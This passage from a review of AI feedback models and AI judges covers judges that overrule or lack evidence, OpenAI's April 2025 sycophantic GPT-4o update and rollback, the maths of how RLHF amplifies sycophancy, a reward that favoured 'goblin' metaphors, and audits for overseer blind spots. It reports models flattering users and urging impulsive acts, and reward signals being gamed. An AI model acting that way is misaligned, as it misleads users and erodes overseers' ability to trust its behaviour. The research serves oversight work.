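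Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) report a similar result in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, where they asked a judge to find factual errors in news summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of wrong sentences the judge flags and the share of correct sentences it leaves alone, so chance is 50 per cent. With the original article, the judge scored 77 per cent. When it also received a good summary written by a person, its score fell to 62 per cent, because it flagged 70 per cent of correct sentences instead of 31 per cent. Kumar and colleagues suggest that it treated facts missing from the human summary as errors, although the article in the same prompt supported them. On questions with a single correct answer, adding a reference answer improved the judge's score.

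AI judges therefore neither always reject nor always accept what they are shown. In the quiz experiments, the false reference usually contradicted something the judge knew well. With the technical standards, the judge had to infer the replacement from two abstracts, while the record stated the opposite outright. The judges may have been following whichever source seemed more certain, but none of these experiments tests that explanation across both tasks.

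GPT-5 may have done well on the quiz questions because it is better than older judges at doing what the task requires, or just because it defers more to whatever is in the prompt. More deference would help with a swapped reference but hurt with an incomplete record, where the later GPT-5.5 did badly. Testing the same judge on both tasks would help show which explanation is right.

### An unchanged verdict can be harmless

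Extra evidence may leave a judge's accuracy unchanged simply because it provides little new information. In *ProofPatch*, Che, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked a judge whether mathematical statements written in the formal language Lean meant the same as their informal versions. A proof checker can supply relevant evidence, such as a counterexample showing that a formal statement is false. When the researchers added such evidence to the prompt, the judge's accuracy went from 84.5 to 84.0 per cent.

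The judge had little room to improve by following the evidence, so this result does not show that it ignored the evidence. The strongest evidence (counterexamples and contradictory assumptions) flagged only 47 of 1,527 statements as unfaithful, and the judge agreed on 40 of them. In the remaining seven cases, the human labels matched the evidence five times and the judge's verdict twice. Always following this evidence would therefore have corrected five verdicts and made two correct ones wrong, raising accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

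When a judge and the evidence rarely disagree, overall accuracy can't show whether the judge overrules the evidence. Only the seven cases where they disagreed can show this, and they are too few to support a general conclusion. Che and colleagues also used only one judge, the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B.

### When the judge never sees the requirements

A judge that lacks the necessary information can do harm without overruling anything. Kumar and colleagues studied this with instructions that a program can check, such as a limit on length or a required keyword. A language model wrote an answer, a judge criticised it, and the model used the criticism to revise it. A program then counted how many requirements the revised answer met.

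| Feedback to the model | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Before any revision | 84% |
| From a judge that saw only the answer | 70% |
| An instruction to revise, with no criticism | 87% |
| From a judge that also saw the instructions | 88% |
| An exact list of the failed requirements | 90% |

The uninformed judge's criticism led the model to fix 90 failed requirements and break 331 that it had met. With no criticism, the model fixed 98 and broke 56. In a smaller run with three rounds of feedback from the uninformed judge, the share of requirements that the model met fell in every round, from 85 per cent to 68 per cent.

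Unlike the judges that overruled a reference, this one could improve once it was given the missing text. Using a more capable judge does little to make up for missing text. In a separate test on 1,100 factual claims, three judges of very different prices had balanced accuracies of 57 to 59 per cent without the source document and 78 to 80 per cent with it.

Missing information can also give a judge's own beliefs more influence. In another test by Kumar and colleagues, a judge had to spot false answers without the background text. It wrongly flagged 20 per cent of correct answers when given only the answer, and 54 per cent when also given the question. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led the judge to form its own answer and mark down anything else, although the two prompts were also worded differently. When the judge was given the background text as well, it wrongly flagged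 only 15 per cent.

All three authors work at the company Hosho, and they recorded their predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet check when they made them. Only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the standard they had set in advance, and most of the numerical predictions from their theory failed. The result about harmful feedback doesn't depend on that theory. A program scored the revisions, and the harm appeared again with a judge from a different company.

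### Wrong about the facts or about what people want

Most of these experiments vary what a judge believes about the world, such as who played a role or whether a standard is still in force. A feedback model instead consists of beliefs about what people want and how their feedback expresses it. A judge can get all those facts right and still wrongly assume that users prefer long answers.

The two are hard to separate in the quiz experiments. GPT-4o was right that Bing Russell is not Mowgli's enemy, but it graded for truth when the task was to grade for agreement with the reference, so it may have misunderstood what the person wanted. An explicit instruction to use only the reference should remove most of this uncertainty. It cut GPT-4o's gap by 30 to 40 per cent for random swaps, which roughly indicates how much of the gap came from misunderstanding the task. The rest remained even though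 the prompt stated what the person wanted.

The claims with conflicting evidence show the same mixture. Some of the one-sided verdicts probably came from an unclear request, since whether a minor exception makes the evidence "conflicting" depends on what the person means by the word. A fuller definition greatly reduced the number of these verdicts.

Kumar and colleagues came closest to testing a judge that doesn't know what people want. They showed it the user's request with the requirements on format, length and wording removed, as if these were in separate instructions that the judge couldn't see. Revising answers based on its criticism lowered the share of requirements they met by 8 percentage points. The judge presumably relied on its own idea of a good answer. But it never saw the requirements, so the result doesn't show whether it would have kept that idea after seeing evidence against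 it.

None of the five studies gave a judge human feedback that contradicted its assumptions about what people prefer. To test this, experimenters could adapt the swapped-reference design. They could show a judge the choices of twenty users who all preferred short answers, or of twenty who all preferred long ones, and then ask which of two equally accurate answers, one short and one long, those users would like better. If the judge gave the same verdict for both groups, it would be ignoring evidence of what people want, and its knowledge of the facts could not explain the result.

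## A deployed case: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published an account of how a reward signal based on users' approval helped make GPT-4o worse, and why it released the update despite doubts among its testers. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when someone mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the model replied that the idea "has potential".

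### From update to rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the update. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

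Before launch, the update generally did well in offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts. Users also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could confirm or dispel their concern. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

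After the launch, OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before each conversation), and on Monday it started a full rollback. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to give interactive testing more weight, and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. By August, OpenAI reported that it had changed how it uses feedback.

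According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI rolled the model back only as far as a version from late March, which its chief executive had also described as too sycophantic. It went no further back because it wanted to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### The reward signal and the release decision

Using thumbs-up clicks as a reward assumes that approval tracks quality. OpenAI had some reason to believe this, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a thumbs-up is weaker evidence that an answer was good, because a user who doesn't notice that an answer is false or flattering has no reason to object. A reward model can predict these clicks perfectly and still be wrong about quality, like the model described earlier that learned to reward confidence.

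Training already included some evidence against sycophantic answers. If the primary signal had been holding sycophancy in check, it must have given those answers lower scores. Adding the new signal left those scores in place but reduced their influence on the combined reward. OpenAI chose the mix of signals, so this part of the failure concerns how developers weight rewards against each other as well as what a reward can represent.

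The testers' doubts were a different kind of evidence because they never entered the reward. The people deciding on the release heard the doubts and discounted them. A better reward model could have made that decision unnecessary, but could not have corrected it once they had made it.

The favourable A/B tests should have counted for less. They measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between answers, and usage. A model that had learned to win approval would probably do well on these measures whether or not its answers were better. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users in the test were also more likely to return each day, but people may also return to a model because it flatters them. The testers were a more independent check, because they compared the model's behaviour with OpenAI's written principles.

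Discounting the testers could still have been reasonable if they had often objected to updates that turned out well. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, but it doesn't say in its account how often testers had raised similar doubts before.

It is also unclear how specific their warning was. OpenAI writes that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, part of a New York Times investigation that interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, describe a clearer warning. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never became a formal test result. OpenAI overruled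 evidence it already had if the warning was explicit, but mainly failed to collect the evidence it needed if the warning was vague.

### What caused the flattery

OpenAI's account is good evidence of which tests it ran and why it launched the update, because a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing mistake. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs-up signal caused the change in the model's behavior. OpenAI altered several things at once and has not published a comparison with a model that had every change except the new signal. The reward data and the weights on each signal are also private.

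The rollback doesn't show which of the possible causes was responsible either, because it reversed all the changes together. OpenAI says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The newsletter Interconnects says that OpenAI had updated the system prompt as well as the model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's internal review concluded more firmly that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. The review may have included the missing comparison, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

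Replacing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with comparisons might not have solved the problem. ziyunli's blog post *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and that GPT-4o also learned from their choices. If users prefer the flattering answer even when they see both, their choices will favour flattery too.

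### How a small tilt grows

A slight preference for agreement may seem too weak to change a model so visibly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* explains how optimisation can enlarge it. In the ideal case, training with a penalty for drifting from the base model gives each answer a probability proportional to

base probability × exp(t × r)

where r is the answer's reward and t measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose a user states a false belief and the base model agrees with it in a share p of its answers. Training then changes that share by

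p × (1 − p) × (M(agree) − M(correct)) / M(all)

where M is the average of exp(t × r) over the base model's agreeing answers, its correcting answers, or all of them. Agreement becomes more common whenever M(agree) is larger than M(correct).

For example, a base model might agree 20 per cent of the time, and labellers might prefer agreement to correction by 55 to 45. If they consider all agreeing answers equally good, and all correcting answers equally good, the Bradley-Terry reward gap is ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. With the labellers' preference fixed at 55 to 45, the trained model agrees 23 per cent of the time at t = 1, 65 per cent at t = 10 and 93 per cent at t = 20.

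The reward model in this example predicts the labellers' choices exactly, whereas in the equilibrium account of sycophancy the assistant misjudges what users approve of. The only false assumption in this example is that the labellers' choices measure what the developer wants, so a better fit to those choices would not help.

The same arithmetic shows how adding one signal could undo the restraint another provides. The numbers here are invented because OpenAI's are private. Suppose the primary signal scores agreement 0.3 below correction, and user approval scores it 0.5 above. With weights of 90 and 10 per cent, the combined gap is −0.22, and at t = 10 the model agrees in about 3 per cent of its answers. With equal weights, the gap is +0.10 and the model agrees in 40 per cent. Changing the weights can therefore reverse the behaviour even if both signals stay the same.

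*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* suggests that a base model confident in its own knowledge is effectively safe, because p × (1 − p) is then close to zero. The formula supports this only when t is moderate. With the same reward gap of 0.2, a base model that agrees in one answer in a thousand would agree in 5 per cent of answers at t = 20 and in 75 per cent at t = 40.

The paper also derives the smallest change to the reward that prevents any increase, which is to subtract

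ln(M(agree) / M(correct)) / t

from the reward of every agreeing answer. In the example with the 55 to 45 split, this is again 0.2. Developers would need a way to detect agreement that stays accurate while the model trains against it, and the paper does not test the correction.

Labellers might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. The paper conjectures that the effect of shared mistakes is strongest when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answer, as ChatGPT's users do. Interconnects likewise suggests that this arrangement probably produces sycophancy. The conjecture is plausible, and researchers could test it by having the users who asked and independent labellers rate the same answers.

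### Tests on public reward models

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* reports a test for this tilt in three public reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The prompts were factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. The supportive answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, and this share was similar for all three reward models.

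They then had another language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and rarer on the others. The model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

These results support the theory's claim that rewards shape behaviour. Its claim that labellers' preferences shape rewards remains untested, because none of the experiments measured what labellers preferred. The two instructions may also have produced different styles, so a reward model that gives higher scores to an encouraging tone could appear to reward agreement. On most prompts the reward favoured correction, so optimisation doesn't increase sycophancy everywhere.

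### When the tilt gives the wrong prediction

The paper predicts the direction of change from labellers' choices. It takes every pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer and averages the log-odds that labellers prefer the agreeing one. This average equals the gap in mean reward between agreeing and correcting answers if the Bradley-Terry model can represent the labellers' preferences. Otherwise, the average and the gap can have opposite signs, as in the earlier constructed four-answer case.

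In that case, answers A and B agree with the user, and C and D correct the user. The base model gives A 10 per cent of the time, B 50 per cent, C 30 per cent and D 10 per cent.

| Comparison | Share who prefer the first |
|---|---|
| A or B | 49.1% |
| A or C | 41.4% |
| A or D | 12.6% |
| B or C | 35.6% |
| B or D | 98.0% |
| C or D | 5.6% |

The average log-odds in favour of agreement are 0.32, mostly because B beats D by a wide margin. But D beats C and C beats B, so the preferences are circular. The best-fitting rewards are on average 0.07 lower for the agreeing answers than for the correcting ones. Training on those rewards at t = 10 would cut agreement from 60 to 33 per cent, although the log-odds predict a rise.

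Here the misspecified reward model arguably gives the better summary, because labellers choose the agreeing answer in only 48 per cent of the mixed comparisons and one lopsided result dominates the log-odds.

The paper proves that the prediction holds if the average log-odds exceed

average misfit / (δ × (1 − δ))

where the misfit is the gap between true and fitted preference rates on mixed pairs, and all those rates lie between δ and 1 − δ. This is a demanding condition. If the rates lie between 10 and 90 per cent, a misfit of just two percentage points raises the threshold to 0.22, slightly more than the tilt from a 55 to 45 split.

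Comparing mean rewards can wrongly predict the effect of training even when the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat any correction 60 per cent of the time, and the remaining tenth win only 1 per cent of the time. The mean reward for agreement is then slightly lower than for correction. Very light training reduces agreement, but once t is above about 0.1, training increases it, because the trained model produces fewer of the terrible answers and more of the other agreeing ones.

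### A reward that favoured goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes another case in which a reward signal was wrong, though this one fits the pattern of discounted warnings less well. OpenAI's models had come to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. In November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI looked for verbal tics. It found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since that model's launch, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

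After a bigger rise with GPT-5.4, a second investigation traced the habit to "Nerdy", a personality users could select. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate per response elsewhere. OpenAI then compared training outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured outputs with these words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets.

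This is better evidence about the reward than OpenAI has published for the GPT-4o update, because the comparison holds the task fixed, but it is weak evidence that anyone ignored a contradictory signal. OpenAI measured the early rise and judged it minor, which was reasonable for a harmless word. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the reward came from people's judgements, so the fault may not have been in a feedback model.

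The delay still allowed the error to spread. Creature words became more common even without the Nerdy prompt, and some outputs containing them ended up in later training data. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Employees testing that model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, immediately noticed mentions of goblins, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them.

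## Trials of methods for finding blind spots

OpenAI was able to trace the goblins to a reward signal because the odd words were easy to notice and count. Most blind spots don't produce such obvious signs, so developers have to search for them, usually by comparing an overseer's predictions with people's judgements.

### How much error noise should leave

No reward model predicts labels perfectly, because people disagree. Researchers can estimate how much of a model's error comes from this disagreement by having several people label the same pair of answers. If a share p of labellers prefer answer A, even a model that predicts p exactly has an average squared error of p × (1 − p) on a single label. Two random labellers disagree with probability 2 × p × (1 − p), so the smallest possible average squared error is half the rate of disagreement.

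Suppose two labellers judge each pair and disagree on 30 per cent of pairs. Noise then accounts for an average squared error of 0.15. If the model's average squared error is 0.20, the remaining 0.05 is the average squared gap between predicted and true shares. The model's predictions are therefore typically off by about 22 percentage points.

The logarithmic loss used in training makes this comparison harder. If labellers choose at random, the true minimum loss is 0.693. A developer who collects five votes per pair and treats the observed shares as the true ones would calculate an average minimum of 0.577, because small samples tend to be more one-sided than the true split. The developer would then see a gap of 0.116 between the model's loss and the calculated minimum, even though the model cannot improve.

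Other researchers estimate a ceiling on accuracy. *TASTE* (2026) presents a dataset in which five designers judge each pair of AI-generated graphic designs, and reports that a single rater agrees with the majority of the other four 74.1 per cent of the time. This figure is too high because the formula also counts the rater's own vote. When the raters split 3–2, the formula gives 60 per cent. If each rater were compared only with the other four, the three in the majority would each face a tie and the two in the minority would each face an opposing majority, so the average would be 30 per cent, counting ties as half. A model could therefore match a real rater and still appear to do worse.

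Excess error shows that a model has missed something but doesn't identify what it missed. A lack of excess error doesn't prove that an overseer is good, because the test assumes the labels are correct.

### Choices that no single score explains

Developers can also test a whole family of feedback models at once. In a random-utility model, every option has a fixed score, each choice adds random noise to the scores, and the option with the higher total wins. The Bradley-Terry model belongs to this family. If the noise is independent and follows the same distribution for every option, the choices must satisfy *strong stochastic transitivity*. Whenever A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time,

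P(A beats C) ≥ the larger of P(A beats B) and P(B beats C)

The score gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, so A should beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C. If A beats B 70 per cent of the time and B beats C 80 per cent of the time, A must beat C at least 80 per cent of the time. A rate of 65 per cent would break this rule, even though the preferences aren't circular.

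*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) applied this test to seven open-weight language models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person to sacrifice to a runaway car, which US city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. The researchers measured the average shortfall from the rule, then simulated the shortfall that sampling alone would produce if a single score explained the choices. The measured shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated one in nearly all cases.

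The excess remained when Chawla and colleagues held the wording of the prompt and the order of the options fixed, but its size varied. It was 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas and 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on the cities. The simulation relies on an approximation that they justify only for items with similar scores, so an excess as small as 0.02 points means little.

Chawla and colleagues propose that each language model mixes several consistent orderings, much like the three-group panel. A mixture usually predicted new choices at least as well as a single ordering did. But a mixture can't explain why Gemma 4 31B's shortfall on the car dilemmas was 3.3 points more than sampling would produce, because the analysis found only one ordering in that model. They also acknowledge that they can't distinguish several orderings from noise that is correlated between items. A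 mixture of orderings doesn't always reflect a mixture of values, either. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third among the 50 cities in some of its orderings and 41st in another.

The results suggest that a single score per answer often can't summarise an AI judge's comparisons. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on such comparisons would be misspecified, and its ranking could depend on how often each pair appears. This is an inference, because none of the four tasks involved grading answers to a user's request. Developers would have to run the test on the labels, because a reward model's own predictions are computed from one score per answer with the Bradley-Terry formula and so always pass.

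The study doesn't show that individual people break the rule. Only language models were tested with fixed wording and order, and the human votes on the car dilemmas came from many people, so any violations could arise as they did in the panel. The researchers found two orderings in those pooled votes, one with a weight of 59 per cent that protected children and pregnant women, and another with a weight of 26 per cent that protected high-status people. Gemma 4 31B had a single ordering, which resembled only the first of these.

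### Calibration one slice at a time

Large errors on a rare kind of pair can disappear in an average. Suppose ten people independently label each of 500 pairs, and for each pair a model predicts that 90 per cent of people will choose the answer it scores higher. The prediction is correct for 490 pairs, but for the other ten, all about medicines, only 60 per cent choose that answer. If the prediction were right for every pair, the standard error of the observed rate would be √(0.9 × 0.1 / number of labels).

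| | Labels | Observed rate | Shortfall | Standard error | Shortfall in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5,000 | 89.4% | 0.6 points | 0.42 points | 1.4 |
| Medicine pairs | 100 | 60% | 30 points | 3 points | 10 |

The error is obvious in the slice of questions about medicines, but someone has to think of checking that slice, because the overall figure gives no reason for concern. Developers can try many slices if they allow for chance. Among 1,000 slices without any error, about one would still show a shortfall of three standard errors.

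In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) search for slices automatically. For each example, they subtract the model's predicted probability from the outcome (one or zero). They then train a network to place examples with similar errors close together, and average the errors of neighbouring examples. A penalty keeps the network from isolating single examples, which would reproduce noise.

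The trial covered 12 base language models and four datasets, one of which records people's choices between two answers. In 18 of the 48 combinations, the calibration error in the worst slice exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06. On average, each of these slices contained 41 per cent of the test examples. The method can therefore find large regions where errors had cancelled out, but this is little evidence that it would find a group as small as ten pairs in 500.

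*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) shows that information about known biases can improve a method for correcting an AI judge's confidence. The method uses human labels to make corrections wherever numerical representations of the answers reveal a pattern of errors. The researchers measured biases towards an answer's position, its length and the judge's own model family. Without information about how answer pairs were grouped for each bias, the method reduced the calibration errors by a median of 64, 60 and 46 per cent respectively. When the researchers told it which group each pair belonged to, the remaining length error fell by a further 32 per cent on average, and by about half on the largest dataset.

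The corrected judge also agreed with people more often, by 4.6 percentage points on average, so the method was finding real errors. The method's guarantee is weaker for rare groups. If confidence is the same throughout, the upper limit on a named group's remaining error is proportional to 1/√(the group's share of pairs), so it is five times as high for a group with 2 per cent of the pairs as for one with half.

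### Random checks of confident verdicts

Calibration tests can't find errors among pairs that nobody labels, and developers who choose pairs by the overseer's uncertainty leave out those it judges confidently. A simple precaution is to have people also check a random sample of the confident verdicts, each selected with a known probability.

For example, an overseer might give 100,000 verdicts and be confident in 90,000 of them. People check 900 of the confident verdicts (1 per cent) and reject 18. They also check 2,000 of the other 10,000 (20 per cent) and reject 400. Dividing the rejections by the sampling rates gives an estimated 1,800 errors among the confident verdicts and 2,000 among the rest. Almost half of the estimated errors are therefore among the confident verdicts, which a search guided by uncertainty would have skipped.

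Finding a small blind spot takes many random checks. If a share q of confident verdicts is wrong, n random checks miss every error with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. When one verdict in 1,000 is wrong, it takes about 3,000 checks to have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one error, and one error rarely reveals a pattern.

Developers may also need to repeat the checks when the system they are evaluating changes. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates can depend on the records of agents' actions that it reads, so a rate measured on one agent doesn't necessarily apply to another. The paper recommends random audits and a *confidence sequence*, a running interval for the error rate that stays valid however often developers recalculate it. Ordinary 95 per cent intervals lose their guarantee if developers recalculate them after every check and stop at the first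 alarm. The protocol has not yet been tested on real agent evaluations with live AI judges.

Using a second AI for the checks would be cheaper, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares AI judges with cheaper evaluators called decision models. On the 84 pairs where one decision model, Jev, was most confidently wrong, the AI judges gave the same answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96 per cent. The rate expected from their behaviour on similar pairs was 50 per cent.

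Some of these errors are debatable, because 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors on pairs rated by several people were on pairs where the raters disagreed. But disagreement can't explain the repeated errors on pairs where the raters were unanimous. On a health benchmark, the judges repeated 44 per cent of another decision model's confident errors, against an expected 25 per cent. A second AI's agreement is therefore weak evidence that a confident verdict is right.

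Human checkers have blind spots as well, so some of the checks need experts or outside evidence.

### Comparing what people and overseers reward

Random checks produce a list of errors, and developers then have to work out what the errors have in common. A feature audit starts from ways two answers can differ, such as tone or level of detail. Developers estimate how well each feature predicts people's choices and how well it predicts the overseer's. A feature that predicts people's choices but not the overseer's is a candidate blind spot. The comparison also reveals the opposite fault, a feature that only the overseer rewards.

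*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features chosen in advance: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote answers to strengthen one feature at a time, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, the features correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a strong reward model's. AI judges preferred the flattering version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people preferred it about half the time.

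The rewriting changes mainly one feature, so this design gives better evidence of cause than correlations in existing data, as swapped references did for AI judges. Bharadwaj and colleagues also report that the overseers contradicted the human majority in 39 per cent of cases, but some of those disagreements could come from chance in who was asked. If 60 per cent of people prefer an answer, most of a random group of three will choose the other one 35 per cent of the time, and an overseer that always picked the more popular answer would then contradict the group's majority.

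Newer methods don't need a list of suspected blind spots. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) turned preference data into written principles. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that describes each example with a few active features out of a larger set. The autoencoder is applied to the difference between numerical representations of two answers. It learns 32 features, about four of which are active for any pair. A language model describes each feature from five examples, and a second model tests the description on 300 others. A regression then estimates how each feature affects people's choices after accounting for answer length.

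The analysis covered seven datasets. LMArena users' strongest preference was against refusals, which lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. The readable features captured 67 per cent of a trained reward model's improvement over chance. In one dataset, where some labellers had explained their choices, at least one active feature matched the explanation 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for randomly chosen inactive features.

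Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, used the same approach to compare people's preferences with those of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on about 27,700 pairs of answers. All three judges favoured answers that stressed concrete structures and measurable processes, while people leaned towards answers that stressed flexibility and accepting uncertainty. People also gave more credit than the judges did to answers that framed a situation in terms of personal growth and resilience instead of emotions and empathy.

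These descriptions cover only part of what influences the judges' choices. Of the 32 features, 18 had a reliable description. All 32 predicted the choices with scores of 0.61 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Features that the researchers trained to predict the choices scored 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of them had reliable descriptions.

A surprising difference also needs checking before anyone acts on it. On questions about law and academic life, GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit users only about 30 per cent of the time, which is below the 50 per cent expected by chance. Reversing every label would raise agreement to about 70 per cent, the usual rate on the general data. The difference may be real, but Wedgwood and colleagues would need to rule out reversed labels before concluding that tastes differ.

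Researchers can check a suspected bias by editing answers to see whether the scores change as predicted. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses such edits to filter language models' explanations of reward scores. Six suspected biases remained, including preferences for prestigious language and for uncertainty expressed in numbers. Retraining three reward models to resist these cues improved their results on two tests of bias, so at least some of the explanations were probably right.

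Feature audits can miss classes of blind spots. Movva and colleagues excluded questions with objectively correct answers, partly because the numerical representations are unlikely to record whether an answer is correct. Their method would therefore probably miss an overseer's tolerance for false claims. It also can't measure a preference for a feature that never differs between the two answers in a pair.

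### Several rewards that fit the same feedback

If the more accurate response in every training pair is also the longer one, a reward for accuracy and a reward for length fit the labels equally well. Researchers call this *partial identifiability*. No test of the leftover error can show which reward is wrong, because both make the same predictions on these pairs.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, start from the set of all rewards that fit the feedback. For each possible decision, they find the largest loss that any of these rewards would imply, and choose the decision for which this loss is smallest. Suppose a system has to choose among three answers:

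| Answer | Value if people want accuracy | Value if people want length | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and accurate | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Long and inaccurate | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Medium length, mostly accurate | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The third answer is the cautious choice, with a possible loss of 0.4. Developers can reduce that loss only with different feedback, such as comparisons between short accurate answers and long inaccurate ones. The guarantee holds only if the true reward is in the set, and a misspecified feedback model may have excluded it.

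Bradley-Terry training always leaves one such gap, because adding a constant to every score for the same prompt doesn't change any comparison. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested how this can affect developers who use scores to select the best 30 per cent of answers across many prompts. They subtracted from each score the average score of other answers to the same prompt. Every ranking within a prompt stayed the same, but for six reward models the average helpfulness of the selected answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt couldn't have shown which set of scores was better.

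Developers need a rival explanation before they can interpret even a clear misfit. In the medicine example, three quarters of the labellers may have been guessing while the rest agreed with the model at the predicted rate of 90 per cent, which would produce 60 per cent agreement overall (0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.6). Or all of them may have had firm opinions, and 40 per cent preferred the other answer. *Diffusion Reward Models* reports that repeated ratings of the same answer often form separate, opposed groups, so the second explanation is plausible.

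Asking the same people again would help tell the two explanations apart. If three quarters of them were guessing, only about 62 per cent of the answers would stay the same, whereas people with firm opinions would nearly always give the same answer.

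## Trials of methods for correcting the feedback model

If labellers keep giving the same answers and a reward model still can't fit them, its assumptions about people are probably wrong. Developers can change those assumptions, how people give feedback, or what the reward model responds to. Researchers have proposed methods of each kind but tested some far more than others.

### Modelling what the evaluator believed

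People sometimes approve of something that didn't happen. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes that a learner should treat such approval as approval of the grasp the evaluators believed they saw.

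They describe behaviour by its features, such as whether a program works. The evaluator attaches a value to each feature and gives a score of

score = sum of (believed strength of each feature × its value)

The true worth of the behaviour is the same sum calculated with the actual strengths. If the learner knows what the evaluator believed, it can work out the values from the scores and then apply them to what really happened.

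Lang and Forré illustrate this with an evaluator who misses a security flaw in a program. Suppose a working program is worth 2 to her and a flaw lowers that value by 5.

| Program | What is true | What she believes | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Works, no flaw | Works, no flaw | 2 |
| 2 | Works, hidden flaw | Works, no flaw | 2 |
| 3 | Works, obvious flaw | Works, flaw | −3 |

From the first two scores alone, a learner that assumes she sees everything infers that flaws don't affect a program's worth. A learner that models her beliefs can infer nothing about flaws from these scores, because they fit any value for a flaw, even a positive one. With the third score, it can infer that a flaw is worth −3 − 2 = −5. It can then correctly value program 2 at −3, although she gave it a 2.

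The third score helps the first learner much less. The learner has two flawed programs with an average score of −0.5, so it estimates the penalty for a flaw at 2.5. If she notices a share s of the flaws, its estimate is 5s. If she notices 10 per cent of them, the estimate is 0.5, and an AI trained on it would accept a flaw in exchange for anything worth more than 0.5.

A belief model thus gives the direction of an error, which Gaikwad's calibration oracle does not. But a belief model works only if people notice each kind of flaw at least sometimes, because their scores can't show how much harm a flaw does if nobody ever notices it.

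### Covering an unknown belief model

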